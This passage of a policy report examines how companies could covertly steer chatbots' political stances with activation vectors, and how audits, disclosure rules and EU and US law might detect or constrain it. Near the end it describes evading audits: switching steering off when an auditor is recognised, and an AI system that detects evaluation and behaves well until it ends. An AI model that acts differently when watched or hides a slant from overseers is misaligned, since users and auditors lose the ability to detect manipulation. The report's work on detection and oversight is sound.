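To refute the concern that steering persuades users, the whole confidence interval for the gap has to lie below a threshold that the researchers chose in advance. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. With 1,770 people per arm and a baseline measure, the margin of error on the gap is about 1 point either way, so if steering had no effect, the trial would very probably rule out a gap of 2 points. Whether 2 points is small enough to ignore depends on how many people receive steered answers and how close the votes are that those answers might affect.

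Readers in the random-vector arm should end up with about the same views as readers of the unsteered answers. If their views differ noticeably, part of each steered arm's effect could come from disturbing the model rather than from the stance. The gap between the two steered arms would be less affected, as long as the disturbance is similar in both directions.

If steered and prompted texts had about the same effect per stance point, researchers would not need a new trial for every vector. They would still need texts to rate, and a company that steers its own closed model has no obligation to provide examples with the vector on and off.

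## How hidden steering can be detected and disclosed

Outsiders can find a political lean in a chatbot's answers without the company's help, but they need access to the running model to show that a steering vector caused it. A user usually sees one answer, an outside auditor can collect thousands, and an inspector inside the company can examine the code, logs and activations. If the company disclosed the steering, nobody would need to detect it, although experimental results are mixed on how much a warning protects readers.

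### What a user can notice

Readers can rarely detect a mild slant from a single answer. The answer may stress higher pay more than cuts in hours even though every sentence is true, and someone who sees only that answer has nothing to compare it with.

A user who suspects steering can ask the chatbot for the best case for the increase and, in a new conversation, the best case against it. If one answer is a confident essay and the other is mostly caveats, the chatbot may be slanted. But the evidence may also be stronger on one side, or the difference may be due to chance, since a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. Ruling out chance takes many more answers than a user is likely to collect.

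### Paired-prompt audits

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines covert political bias as treating matching topics from opposing political sides asymmetrically. A model can do this without stating a position, for example by adding caveats to one side's arguments or asking for stronger proof from it. Each choice could be defensible alone, so the bias shows only when someone compares many answers.

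The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model must argue both for and against each subject. In one example, when asked to criticize Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm and blamed them on the religion and its institutions. It declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique that blamed the harms on particular governments and extremist movements.

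A model judge then rates the answers on two measures. For Sentiment Consistency, it compares the rhetoric of the two answers in a pair and rates the difference as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. It uses a list of 38 techniques in seven categories, including cherry-picking and "nut-picking", which means presenting a side's most extreme members as typical. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues average each set of ratings into a percentage, where higher is better.

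The evaluation scores both even-handedness and helpfulness because a model could do well on either one by taking a shortcut. A model that hedges about everything treats both sides alike but helps nobody. A model that argues for whatever the user requests is helpful but may use slanted rhetoric each time.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
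| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Low scores are therefore normal, even though there is no evidence that anyone steered these models. A model can acquire a lean from its training data or from the people who rated its answers, so finding a lean does not prove that someone used a steering vector.

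The last row shows the effect of further training on about 1,000 prompts, where the model was rewarded for balanced and helpful answers. The trained model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on a separate test, built by Anthropic's researchers, of whether a model helps both sides equally. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 as the judge when measuring the results. The ranking of models stayed the same with other judges, but the judges could still all miss the same things.

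The two scores also don't show an auditor which side a model favours. Sentiment Consistency measures only how differently the model treats the two sides. Helpfulness Consistency averages separate ratings, so a model that helps one side fully and refuses the other can score the same as a model that half-helps both. An auditor should therefore report each side's score separately and subtract one from the other.

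The topics come from American and other Western politics, and each test is a single exchange. A good score on the 50 pairs is therefore weak evidence about how a chatbot answers on other topics, or whether a lean builds up over a long conversation. Equal treatment also isn't always the right standard. If the evidence that a higher minimum wage raises pay is stronger than the evidence that it destroys jobs, an accurate chatbot will sound more confident about the effect on pay.

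Collecting enough chatbot answers to detect a slant is much easier than recruiting enough people to measure persuasion. An auditor needs about 1,570 answers from each of two versions of a chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD difference in stance, according to the formula for comparing two groups. A program can collect that many in an afternoon. An audit could therefore detect a mild slant even if an experiment large enough to show that it persuades people would cost too much.

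### Comparing answers over time

A sudden change in a chatbot's lean is easier to investigate than a constant lean, because an auditor can look for what the company changed that week. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes an audit of this kind during the 2024 US election. From July to November, researchers sent more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily and collected over 16 million responses. For the 2026 midterms, MIT researchers built the LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard that, according to *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026), tracks popular chatbots' answers in real time.

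*New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, xAI's chatbot, under each of the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. According to the *Times* result quoted by FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, 2025, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues.

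The reporters could link these changes to particular instructions because they had the old prompts. Nobody outside xAI could have rerun an old steering vector in the same way.

### Checking that a service runs the stated model

An auditor can also test whether a service produces the same text as the model it claims to run, without judging anyone's politics. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts. One comes from a trusted reference, such as the weights that Meta publishes for Llama, and the other from the service. Their best test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then calculates:

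distance = average match within the reference sample + average match within the service's sample − 2 × average match between the samples

Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. Two answers from the reference model to the same prompt match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If the service ran the reference model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be about zero.

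To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the splits produce a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the service's text really differs from the reference.

The test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test detected the mildest compression much less often. Gao and colleagues also trained a model further on computer code, then tested it on the unrelated task of continuing Wikipedia paragraphs. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

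They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 produced text that differed from the output of Meta's weights. Each test cost less than $1.

Gao and colleagues did not try steering vectors, but their test should be able to detect steering, at least on prompts where the vector has a clear effect, because steering changes the probability of each next token. A positive result would not identify the cause, because compression, a watermark or a different model could also change the output. It also would not show which side the text favoured, so the auditor would need to run a paired-prompt audit too.

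The test also needs reference answers from an unsteered model. The weights of a closed model like ChatGPT aren't public, so the auditor has to use earlier answers from the same service. If the company was already steering the model when it gave those answers, both samples contain the effect and the distance between them stays near zero. An open-weight model with a stance built into its published weights would also pass, because the reference answers would contain the same stance.

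*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to three services that resell access to well-known models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 produced different text from the official versions on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Why auditors need real accounts

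Most audits send questions through an API, the connection that programs use, rather than the app ordinary people use. The app may add a system prompt, search tools and a memory of the user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports an audit conducted through users' own accounts.

In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each installed a browser extension that asked political questions in their account and recorded the replies. The extension asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being given information about whether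 ChatGPT had used its memory.

CITP repeated the questions to separate the effect of memory from chance. Even without memory, two answers to the same question differ a little, so CITP used that difference as the baseline. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 SD more than that baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party.

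The slant was seldom explicit. The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone hardly differed, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. CITP describes these results as preliminary.

An audit through an API would miss this effect because the model has no memory of the user there. Averaging over real users could hide it too. If 80 Democrats got answers 0.1 SD further left and 80 Republicans got answers 0.1 SD further right, the average would not change. The same would happen if a company steered a model in different directions for different users, so auditors have to compare groups of users as well as check the overall average.

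Memory can also cause a false alarm. If a Democrat and a Republican get different answers about the minimum wage, the cause may be the chatbot's memory of their earlier conversations rather than steering. Turning memory off helps, but CITP notes that the chatbot can often still access the user's full name, rough location and usage data.

### What an inspector inside the company can prove

An inspector with access to the running model can determine whether steering causes its stance. The inspector would run the text of a recorded conversation through both the public version of the model and a clean copy, then compare their activations layer by layer. If software adds a fixed vector at layer 18, the activations match before the addition and differ by exactly αv immediately after it, at every steered token. In the earlier three-number model, with v = (2, 0, −2) and α = 0.5, that difference would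 be (1, 0, −1).

The inspector would then ask the same questions about the minimum wage with the vector on and off. If the stance of the answers changes only when the vector is on, the vector caused the change. For a stance built into the weights, the inspector would instead compare the weights with an earlier version.

Reading partisanship from the activations is less conclusive. Tam's probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets well, but an unsteered model summarising a Republican speech might also score as Republican. Tam's later study found that formal, numbered text raised the score too. A probe could help an inspector choose which of a million conversations to examine, but a high score doesn't prove that anyone steered the model.

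The code and logs would show when the vector was active, on which topics and for which users. They might not show why the company used it, since a vector can also correct a lean the model already has. The texts used to build the vector, and the messages in which staff approved it, would be better evidence of its purpose.

The inspector also has to know that the inspected version is the one the public uses. Gao's test could help by comparing answers from ordinary accounts against those from the inspected copy. There is no known published inspection of this kind for political steering in a public chatbot.

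### What Grok's published prompts can and cannot reveal

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Newsday reported examples from exchanges about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the replies because they made nearly identical points.

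xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

Readable prompts have helped outsiders detect a slant. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), users saw that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction's purpose was clear from its wording, so nobody had to run an experiment to find it. Users complained, and xAI removed the instruction.

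But a published prompt is useful only if it is the one the company runs. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic comments, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line was missing from xAI's published prompts, and urged the company to update them automatically. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers that November and found that only Anthropic and xAI released the prompts of their main chatbots.

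The company behind Grok, whose GitHub page is now under the name SpaceXAI, publishes an archive of prompts for the Grok assistant and its bot on X. Even a complete archive of prompts would not contain a steering vector. If a company added a vector that shifted its model's stance on the minimum wage, its published prompt would stay the same, and readers would still find an instruction to be fair.

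If a clean copy of the model were available, an auditor could run the published prompt on it and compare its answers with the public chatbot's. A difference would suggest a cause outside the prompt, but not necessarily a steering vector. For example, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. xAI attributed this to the model's own reasoning about which company had built it (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

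### Notices, change logs and confidential reports

Disclosure has to cover the steering itself. A company could put a notice beside each affected answer, record the steering in a public log or report it confidentially to a regulator. These disclosures have different readers and should contain different information.

| Form | Main readers | What it should contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
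| Notice beside the answer | The user | A statement that the company has adjusted answers on this topic, the side it favours, and a link to the unadjusted answer | People may stop reading it |
| Public change log | Auditors and journalists | The date, the products and topics affected, the method used, the intended effect, and results of matched questions before and after | Outsiders cannot easily tell if an entry is missing |
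| Confidential report | The regulator | The vector, its layer and strength, the code that applies it, the texts behind it, the conditions for switching it on, who approved it, and answers with it on and off | The public has to trust the regulator |

A notice on a minimum-wage answer might read, "We have adjusted this answer to favour a higher minimum wage." Users would see it while reading the answer that might sway them. A vaguer notice, such as "This answer may reflect adjustments to our model", would be true of almost any chatbot and would not inform users that the answer had been steered towards a higher minimum wage.

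The change log would be more useful to auditors. If their daily tests show that a chatbot's answers on wages moved left on March 3, they can look for an entry on that date. If there is none, they can ask the company to explain the shift, though the cause might be a change in the model's search results rather than concealed steering. The log should include steering that a company considers harmless, because steering can affect topics it wasn't meant to change. For example, steering with Anthropic's abortion feature also changed answers about immigration.

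The confidential report can include details that a company would not want competitors to see, and gives the regulator enough information to repeat the on-and-off test. Existing reporting forms may not cover these details. The passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes from the European Union's code of practice covers a model's intended principles and system prompt, but does not mention changes to activations.

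A company that is secretly trying to influence its users is unlikely to disclose its steering voluntarily. For such a company, the main effect of a disclosure rule is that hiding the steering requires a false statement, which an inspector or a whistleblower could expose.

### Whether telling people helps

The most common proposal, labelling text as AI-generated, appears to do little against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

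Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Although 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, their opinions moved by almost the same amount as those of people who saw no label, with a difference of 0.11 points (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label may still have a small protective effect, but probably not one larger than about 18% of the average shift.

Earlier findings on labels were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments much less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. In any case, people who use a chatbot already know that an AI is writing but don't know that the company has chosen a side.

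Warnings about bias have had more effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models have biases, in no particular direction, and that companies try to correct them. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and one of these groups also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

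People who saw the blank screen moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who got the stronger partisan warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less, and those who got the milder one moved 0.93 points, or 23% less. The share who abandoned their original view fell from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger warning. People who got that warning also wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply disengaged.

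However, the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, and it was arguing for the expert consensus. The warnings made people less willing to accept a correction and slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots. A politician who falsely accused a chatbot of bias might have the same effect. A notice should therefore appear only where a company has slanted an answer, or it will make honest answers less persuasive too.

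*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that AI models can have motives besides accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning named no party. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against the person's initial view.

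Without a warning, people moved about 8.4 points out of 100 towards the model's position. Across both experiments, warnings reduced this movement by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Trust in AI fell by 0.83 points, which was not statistically significant.

Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, and the one that named the side reduced it by 3.50. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so naming the side could still matter.

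These results seem to conflict with Williams-Ceci's experiments on writing assistants, in which warnings did not help. A general warning worked for Orchinik and Rand, so vagueness alone probably doesn't explain that failure. People may come to believe what they write with an assistant, whereas in a conversation they can argue back. A model that openly disagrees with the user is also easier to recognise as a persuader. A warning might work less well for an answer with a hidden slant, which gives the user less to argue with than a debate does.

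Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions straight after the conversation. Some people who had just read about manipulation may have reported less change because they did not want to seem gullible. Each person saw the warning once, while a daily chatbot user would see a standing notice hundreds of times and might stop noticing it.

Knowing more about AI may also offer some protection. Fisher and colleagues found that slanted chatbots had less effect on people who knew more about language models, though only in some comparisons. The researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, so these people may have been more sceptical from the start.

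No known experiment has tested a notice about steering. Researchers could test notices in the proposed trial by showing the same steered answers on the minimum wage with no notice, an AI label, a general warning or a sentence naming the favoured side. They should also put these notices on unsteered answers to measure how much trust an honest chatbot would lose.

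## Which laws and company rules apply

The main laws on AI and persuasion in the European Union and the United States do not mention activation steering. Whether they cover a steered answer depends on who steered the model, what users knew about it and what harm followed. Three invented cases show the differences:

- A provider secretly steers its chatbot to favour a higher minimum wage.
- A campaign downloads an open-weight model, steers it the same way and puts it on a website for voters.
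- A provider finds that its chatbot leans to one side on the minimum wage, steers it towards balance and tells users.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI systems since February 2, 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added bans on certain sexual imagery but left this one unchanged.

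The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set four conditions for the ban. All four must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The table gives a likely reading for each case.

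| Condition | Secretly steered chatbot | Campaign's chatbot | Disclosed steering towards balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Met | Met | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met | Depends on whether the campaign hides its role | Probably not met |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour | Doubtful if the shift is small | Doubtful if the shift is small | Not met |
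| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not met |

The first condition applies to companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them. It still applies if the campaign chooses an open-weight model, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

The condition on techniques is harder to apply. The usual examples of subliminal influence are images shown too briefly to notice, whereas a steered answer is visible to the user. But the Commission also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. It describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, and cites a consumer-law ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. A secretly steered answer could therefore qualify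 even if every sentence in it were true, especially if the provider advertised the chatbot as impartial.

Invented evidence, such as the false quotations in Tam's completions, would strengthen the case. The Commission allows for accidental errors if the provider has warned users and taken precautions, but a provider that knew its vector produced false quotations would struggle to argue that they were accidental.

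The Commission treats persuasion as lawful when it is transparent and accurate and leaves people able to judge for themselves. A campaign that puts its name on a chatbot and states that the chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage probably stays within those limits. A provider that openly steers its model towards balance is even more likely to do so.

### Why a small shift in opinion may fall short

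A technique counts as material distortion only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission requires a substantial impact "rather than a minor influence". In the experiment closest to stance steering, Velez and colleagues tested a hidden slant on social media and found that it moved opinions by 0.168 SD. If the SD is 25, that is about 4 points out of 100, which most people would call minor.

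The average shift isn't enough to tell whether a steered answer materially distorted anyone's decisions. If the answer raises average support by 3 points, every reader may have moved by 3 points, or one reader in ten may have moved by 30 and the rest not at all. In the second case, a regulator could argue that the answer had materially distorted the decisions of that tenth. Under the guidelines, authorities normally assess how a technique affects an average member of the targeted group, but they may look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. Researchers who want their results to be useful to regulators should therefore report the distribution of shifts as well as the average.

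A provider can also meet this condition by intending to materially distort behaviour, even before anyone has measured an effect. An internal message about changing how people vote would therefore be important evidence. But a company that wanted only to shift opinion by a point or two could deny that it intended a material distortion.

Showing significant harm is probably the bigger obstacle. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, sometimes compounded by wider harm to society. If 200,000 voters read slanted answers before a referendum and 1% of them switched sides, the margin would change by 4,000 votes, which could decide a close result. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also expects the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case. It gives less weight to short-lived, reversible effects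 unless they occur often. The shift in the social media experiment had faded within about nine weeks, which would count against a finding of harm unless the vote took place before the shift faded.

A regulator could instead argue that the vote itself caused financial harm. If steered answers helped to defeat a higher minimum wage, low-paid workers would lose income. The provider would reply that some of them would have lost their jobs if the wage had gone up. To find harm, the regulator would have to decide which side was right about the policy, which is a question for voters. The ban fits better where the harm is personal, such as when steering leads people to give up a benefit they were entitled to.

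Legal commentators have raised similar doubts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly subjective, and notes that profiling people for political targeting could significantly affect them without causing significant harm. Denemark's study of disinformation, *Regulating the Unseen* (2025), calls the term "significant harm" ambiguous. *Regulating AI* (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewording the ban to strengthen its protection.

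### Other EU rules on chatbots and elections

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and to mark generated text in a form that software can read. These duties took effect on August 2, 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then have until December 2, 2026 to add the marking (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

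None of these rules requires a provider to reveal a slant. The secretly steered chatbot complies if it identifies itself as AI and marks its text as AI-generated. Such labels did little to protect readers in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, is a better fit for small effects on many people. It requires the largest services to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to elections and public debate, so a regulator does not have to prove significant harm to any individual. On August 31, 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the law this way, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's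 *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. These duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the campaign's website would not have them.

The July 2026 amendments also affect what evidence regulators can get, because a steering vector is visible only from inside the company. They put the EU's AI Office in charge of chatbots that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company, and of chatbots that are part of a very large platform or search engine. The office can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and keep relevant data. It can also inspect the company's premises and appoint outside auditors. It could therefore order a test that asks the same questions with the vector on and off, which a paired-prompt audit cannot replace.

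Developers of the most advanced models can also follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to the research centre CSET, the code's safety chapter requires developers to assess every such model for four risks, including harmful manipulation. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess the model again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must develop scenarios for how each risk could arise. However, a provider that secretly steered its own chatbot would be assessing its own misconduct, and would be unlikely to include it in a scenario.

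The campaign also faces Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025. It covers messages that political actors spread by any means, and messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative process. A campaign's chatbot would probably count, so the campaign would have to label it as political advertising and name the sponsor. According to the European Commission, campaigns that target their advertising must also explain how they target it, including any use of AI. They may target people online only with personal data that those people supplied and explicitly agreed to share for that purpose. The campaign would not have to disclose the vector, but users would know which side the chatbot supported. It is less clear whether the law also covers a provider that slants its own product, with no client and no advertisement.

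The AI Act separately lists as high-risk systems that are intended to influence how people vote. Duties on record-keeping and human oversight for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027.

### What US law covers

The closest US rule to a ban on stance steering covers only AI that the federal government buys. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Selling a federal agency a chatbot with a hidden vector that steers its stance on the minimum wage would clearly break this rule, but it might not if the developer openly declared the slant. Steering towards balance would help a developer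 comply.

Budget director Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Sellers must at least provide a usage policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about training, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts.

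Changes to activations are not among these examples. The list is open-ended, so an agency could still ask about them, but a seller that answered only the listed questions could omit a steering vector without lying. Vought also advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

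For chatbots sold to the public, the main federal law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions about a product. If a provider promised an impartial chatbot and secretly steered it, the commission could argue that people chose the chatbot because of the promise. It would not have to show that the steering changed anyone's views. A case against a provider that had never promised impartiality would be harder, since the commission would have to show that the provider's silence was misleading. The law gives the commission little authority over a political campaign, which isn't selling anything.

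State consumer-protection laws work in a similar way. Since 2019, California has also banned using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. A chatbot that everyone knows is a chatbot does not break this law, however slanted its answers are. Texas bans building or using AI systems to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, which does not cover ordinary political persuasion.

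Any broader American rule would face a free-speech objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and rejected government interference with those choices to create a better balance of views. A provider could argue that its chatbot's stance is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's endorsement of a candidate. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In a separate *Moody* opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when an AI system makes the choices without a person behind them.

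A company that deliberately steers its chatbot can point to a human decision about what the chatbot should express. Its claim to protection may therefore be stronger than that of a company whose model acquired a stance by accident.

Rules on disclosure are easier to defend than rules on content. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), American courts have given governments more room to make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts about their services. "We have adjusted this answer" is such a fact, but a company could dispute "This answer is biased" because it is a judgement. Deception is also easier to regulate than opinion, and a secretly steered chatbot deceives users by passing as neutral, whereas a newspaper supports a candidate under its own name.

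### What the companies promise

The four best-known American developers have all published rules that favour balance on political topics. These rules mostly describe how the model should behave and seldom restrict what the company may do to it.

OpenAI has made the strongest written commitments. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* commits the company to making ChatGPT objective by default on contested political topics. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, "either directly or indirectly", as quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints*. It is unclear whether this rule also covers an agenda that OpenAI gives a model. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI partly fills this gap by promising to be more open when it changes its models' behaviour in significant ways, and gives system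 messages and local laws as examples. A steering vector would fit the purpose of that promise, but OpenAI does not mention it.

OpenAI also tests for political bias. The news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objects that OpenAI never defined bias in its research. OpenAI instead measured behaviours such as covering only one side or presenting political opinions as the model's own. A steered answer that mentioned both sides but gave better arguments for one might pass such a test.

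Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive ones. The constitution also includes a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test works for behaviour that the model can notice and refuse, but a steering vector changes the computation that produces the answer, so the model may not be able to do either.

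Google has said it designed Gemini to offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. Its prohibited-use policy forbids misleading people about democratic processes, but that policy binds users, not Google. xAI's main commitment is to publish Grok's prompts, which would not reveal a steering vector. In July 2025, those prompts included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy.

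These promises can still have legal force. If a company advertises objectivity, the Federal Trade Commission can compare that claim with the company's conduct. This could discourage companies from promising anything, which is one argument for setting minimum standards by law.

### A duty to record and report steering

Lawmakers could require providers to record every vector they use on contested political issues and report it to a regulator. This would take little extra work, since the vector already exists as a file and someone had to approve its use. An inspector could use the record to see where to look and what the company meant to achieve. Anthropic dropped its hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 after researchers objected, which suggests that disclosure can also change behaviour.

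A provider could avoid a duty that named only steering vectors by getting a similar slant from a system prompt or further training, so the duty would have to cover any change meant to alter a model's stance. It would still miss accidental effects on other topics. Someone would also have to decide which issues are contested, and a government that drew up the list could use it to pressure companies whose answers it disliked.

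Many developers would object that every model has some lean and that steering can reduce it. Suppose raters score answers on the minimum wage from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for). One provider secretly steers its chatbot from −0.2 to −0.7, while another openly steers its chatbot from −1.0 to −0.3. The second provider made the larger change but ended up closer to balance. A rule against large changes would penalize it for correcting a bias, and a rule against any remaining lean would penalize both providers, along with others that had never adjusted their models. The objection is therefore strong against a ban on steering but much weaker against a duty to report it, provided that the report includes the scores before and after.

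### Independent audits

Audits would test a company's claims instead of relying on them, which answers Hickok's criticism of self-evaluation. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest services to undergo independent audits, and ChatGPT will now have to as well.

Auditors would need a standard, however. No commercial model did well on consistent rhetoric in Phan and colleagues' test, so a strict pass mark would fail every chatbot tested, while a lenient one would allow a good deal of slant. Equal treatment is also the wrong goal where the evidence favours one side. If a government agency chose the topics and the scoring, its politics could affect the results. Publishing the questions and scores and using several auditors with different methods would reduce that risk but not remove it.

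A provider could also switch the vector off whenever it recognised an auditor. The European Commission gives a similar example of a deceptive technique, in which an AI system learns to detect an evaluation and behaves well until it ends. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by collecting answers through ordinary users' accounts. Small hosts of open-weight models might be unable to afford a full audit, so lawmakers would probably have to exempt them. A campaign could then avoid scrutiny by using an exempt host.

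### A rule based on effects

Lawmakers could instead ignore the technique and regulate what happens to readers. A good argument for this is that the same paragraph persuades equally well whether a vector or a prompt produced it. Such a rule would also stay relevant when companies adopt new techniques. The AI Act's ban takes this approach only in part, because it requires a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique as well as actual or likely harm.

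Proof would be the main difficulty. Researchers would need thousands of people in each group to detect a shift as small as the one in the basic income experiment, and they would then have to repeat the work for other topics and later versions of the model. A provider could also change its vector before the results came out.

A rule that punished chatbots only for having large effects would also discourage honest argument and leave subtle deception unpunished. In that experiment, the chatbot that argued openly moved people about ten times as far as the one that argued in secret. A chatbot that corrects a false belief with good evidence can also move people a long way.

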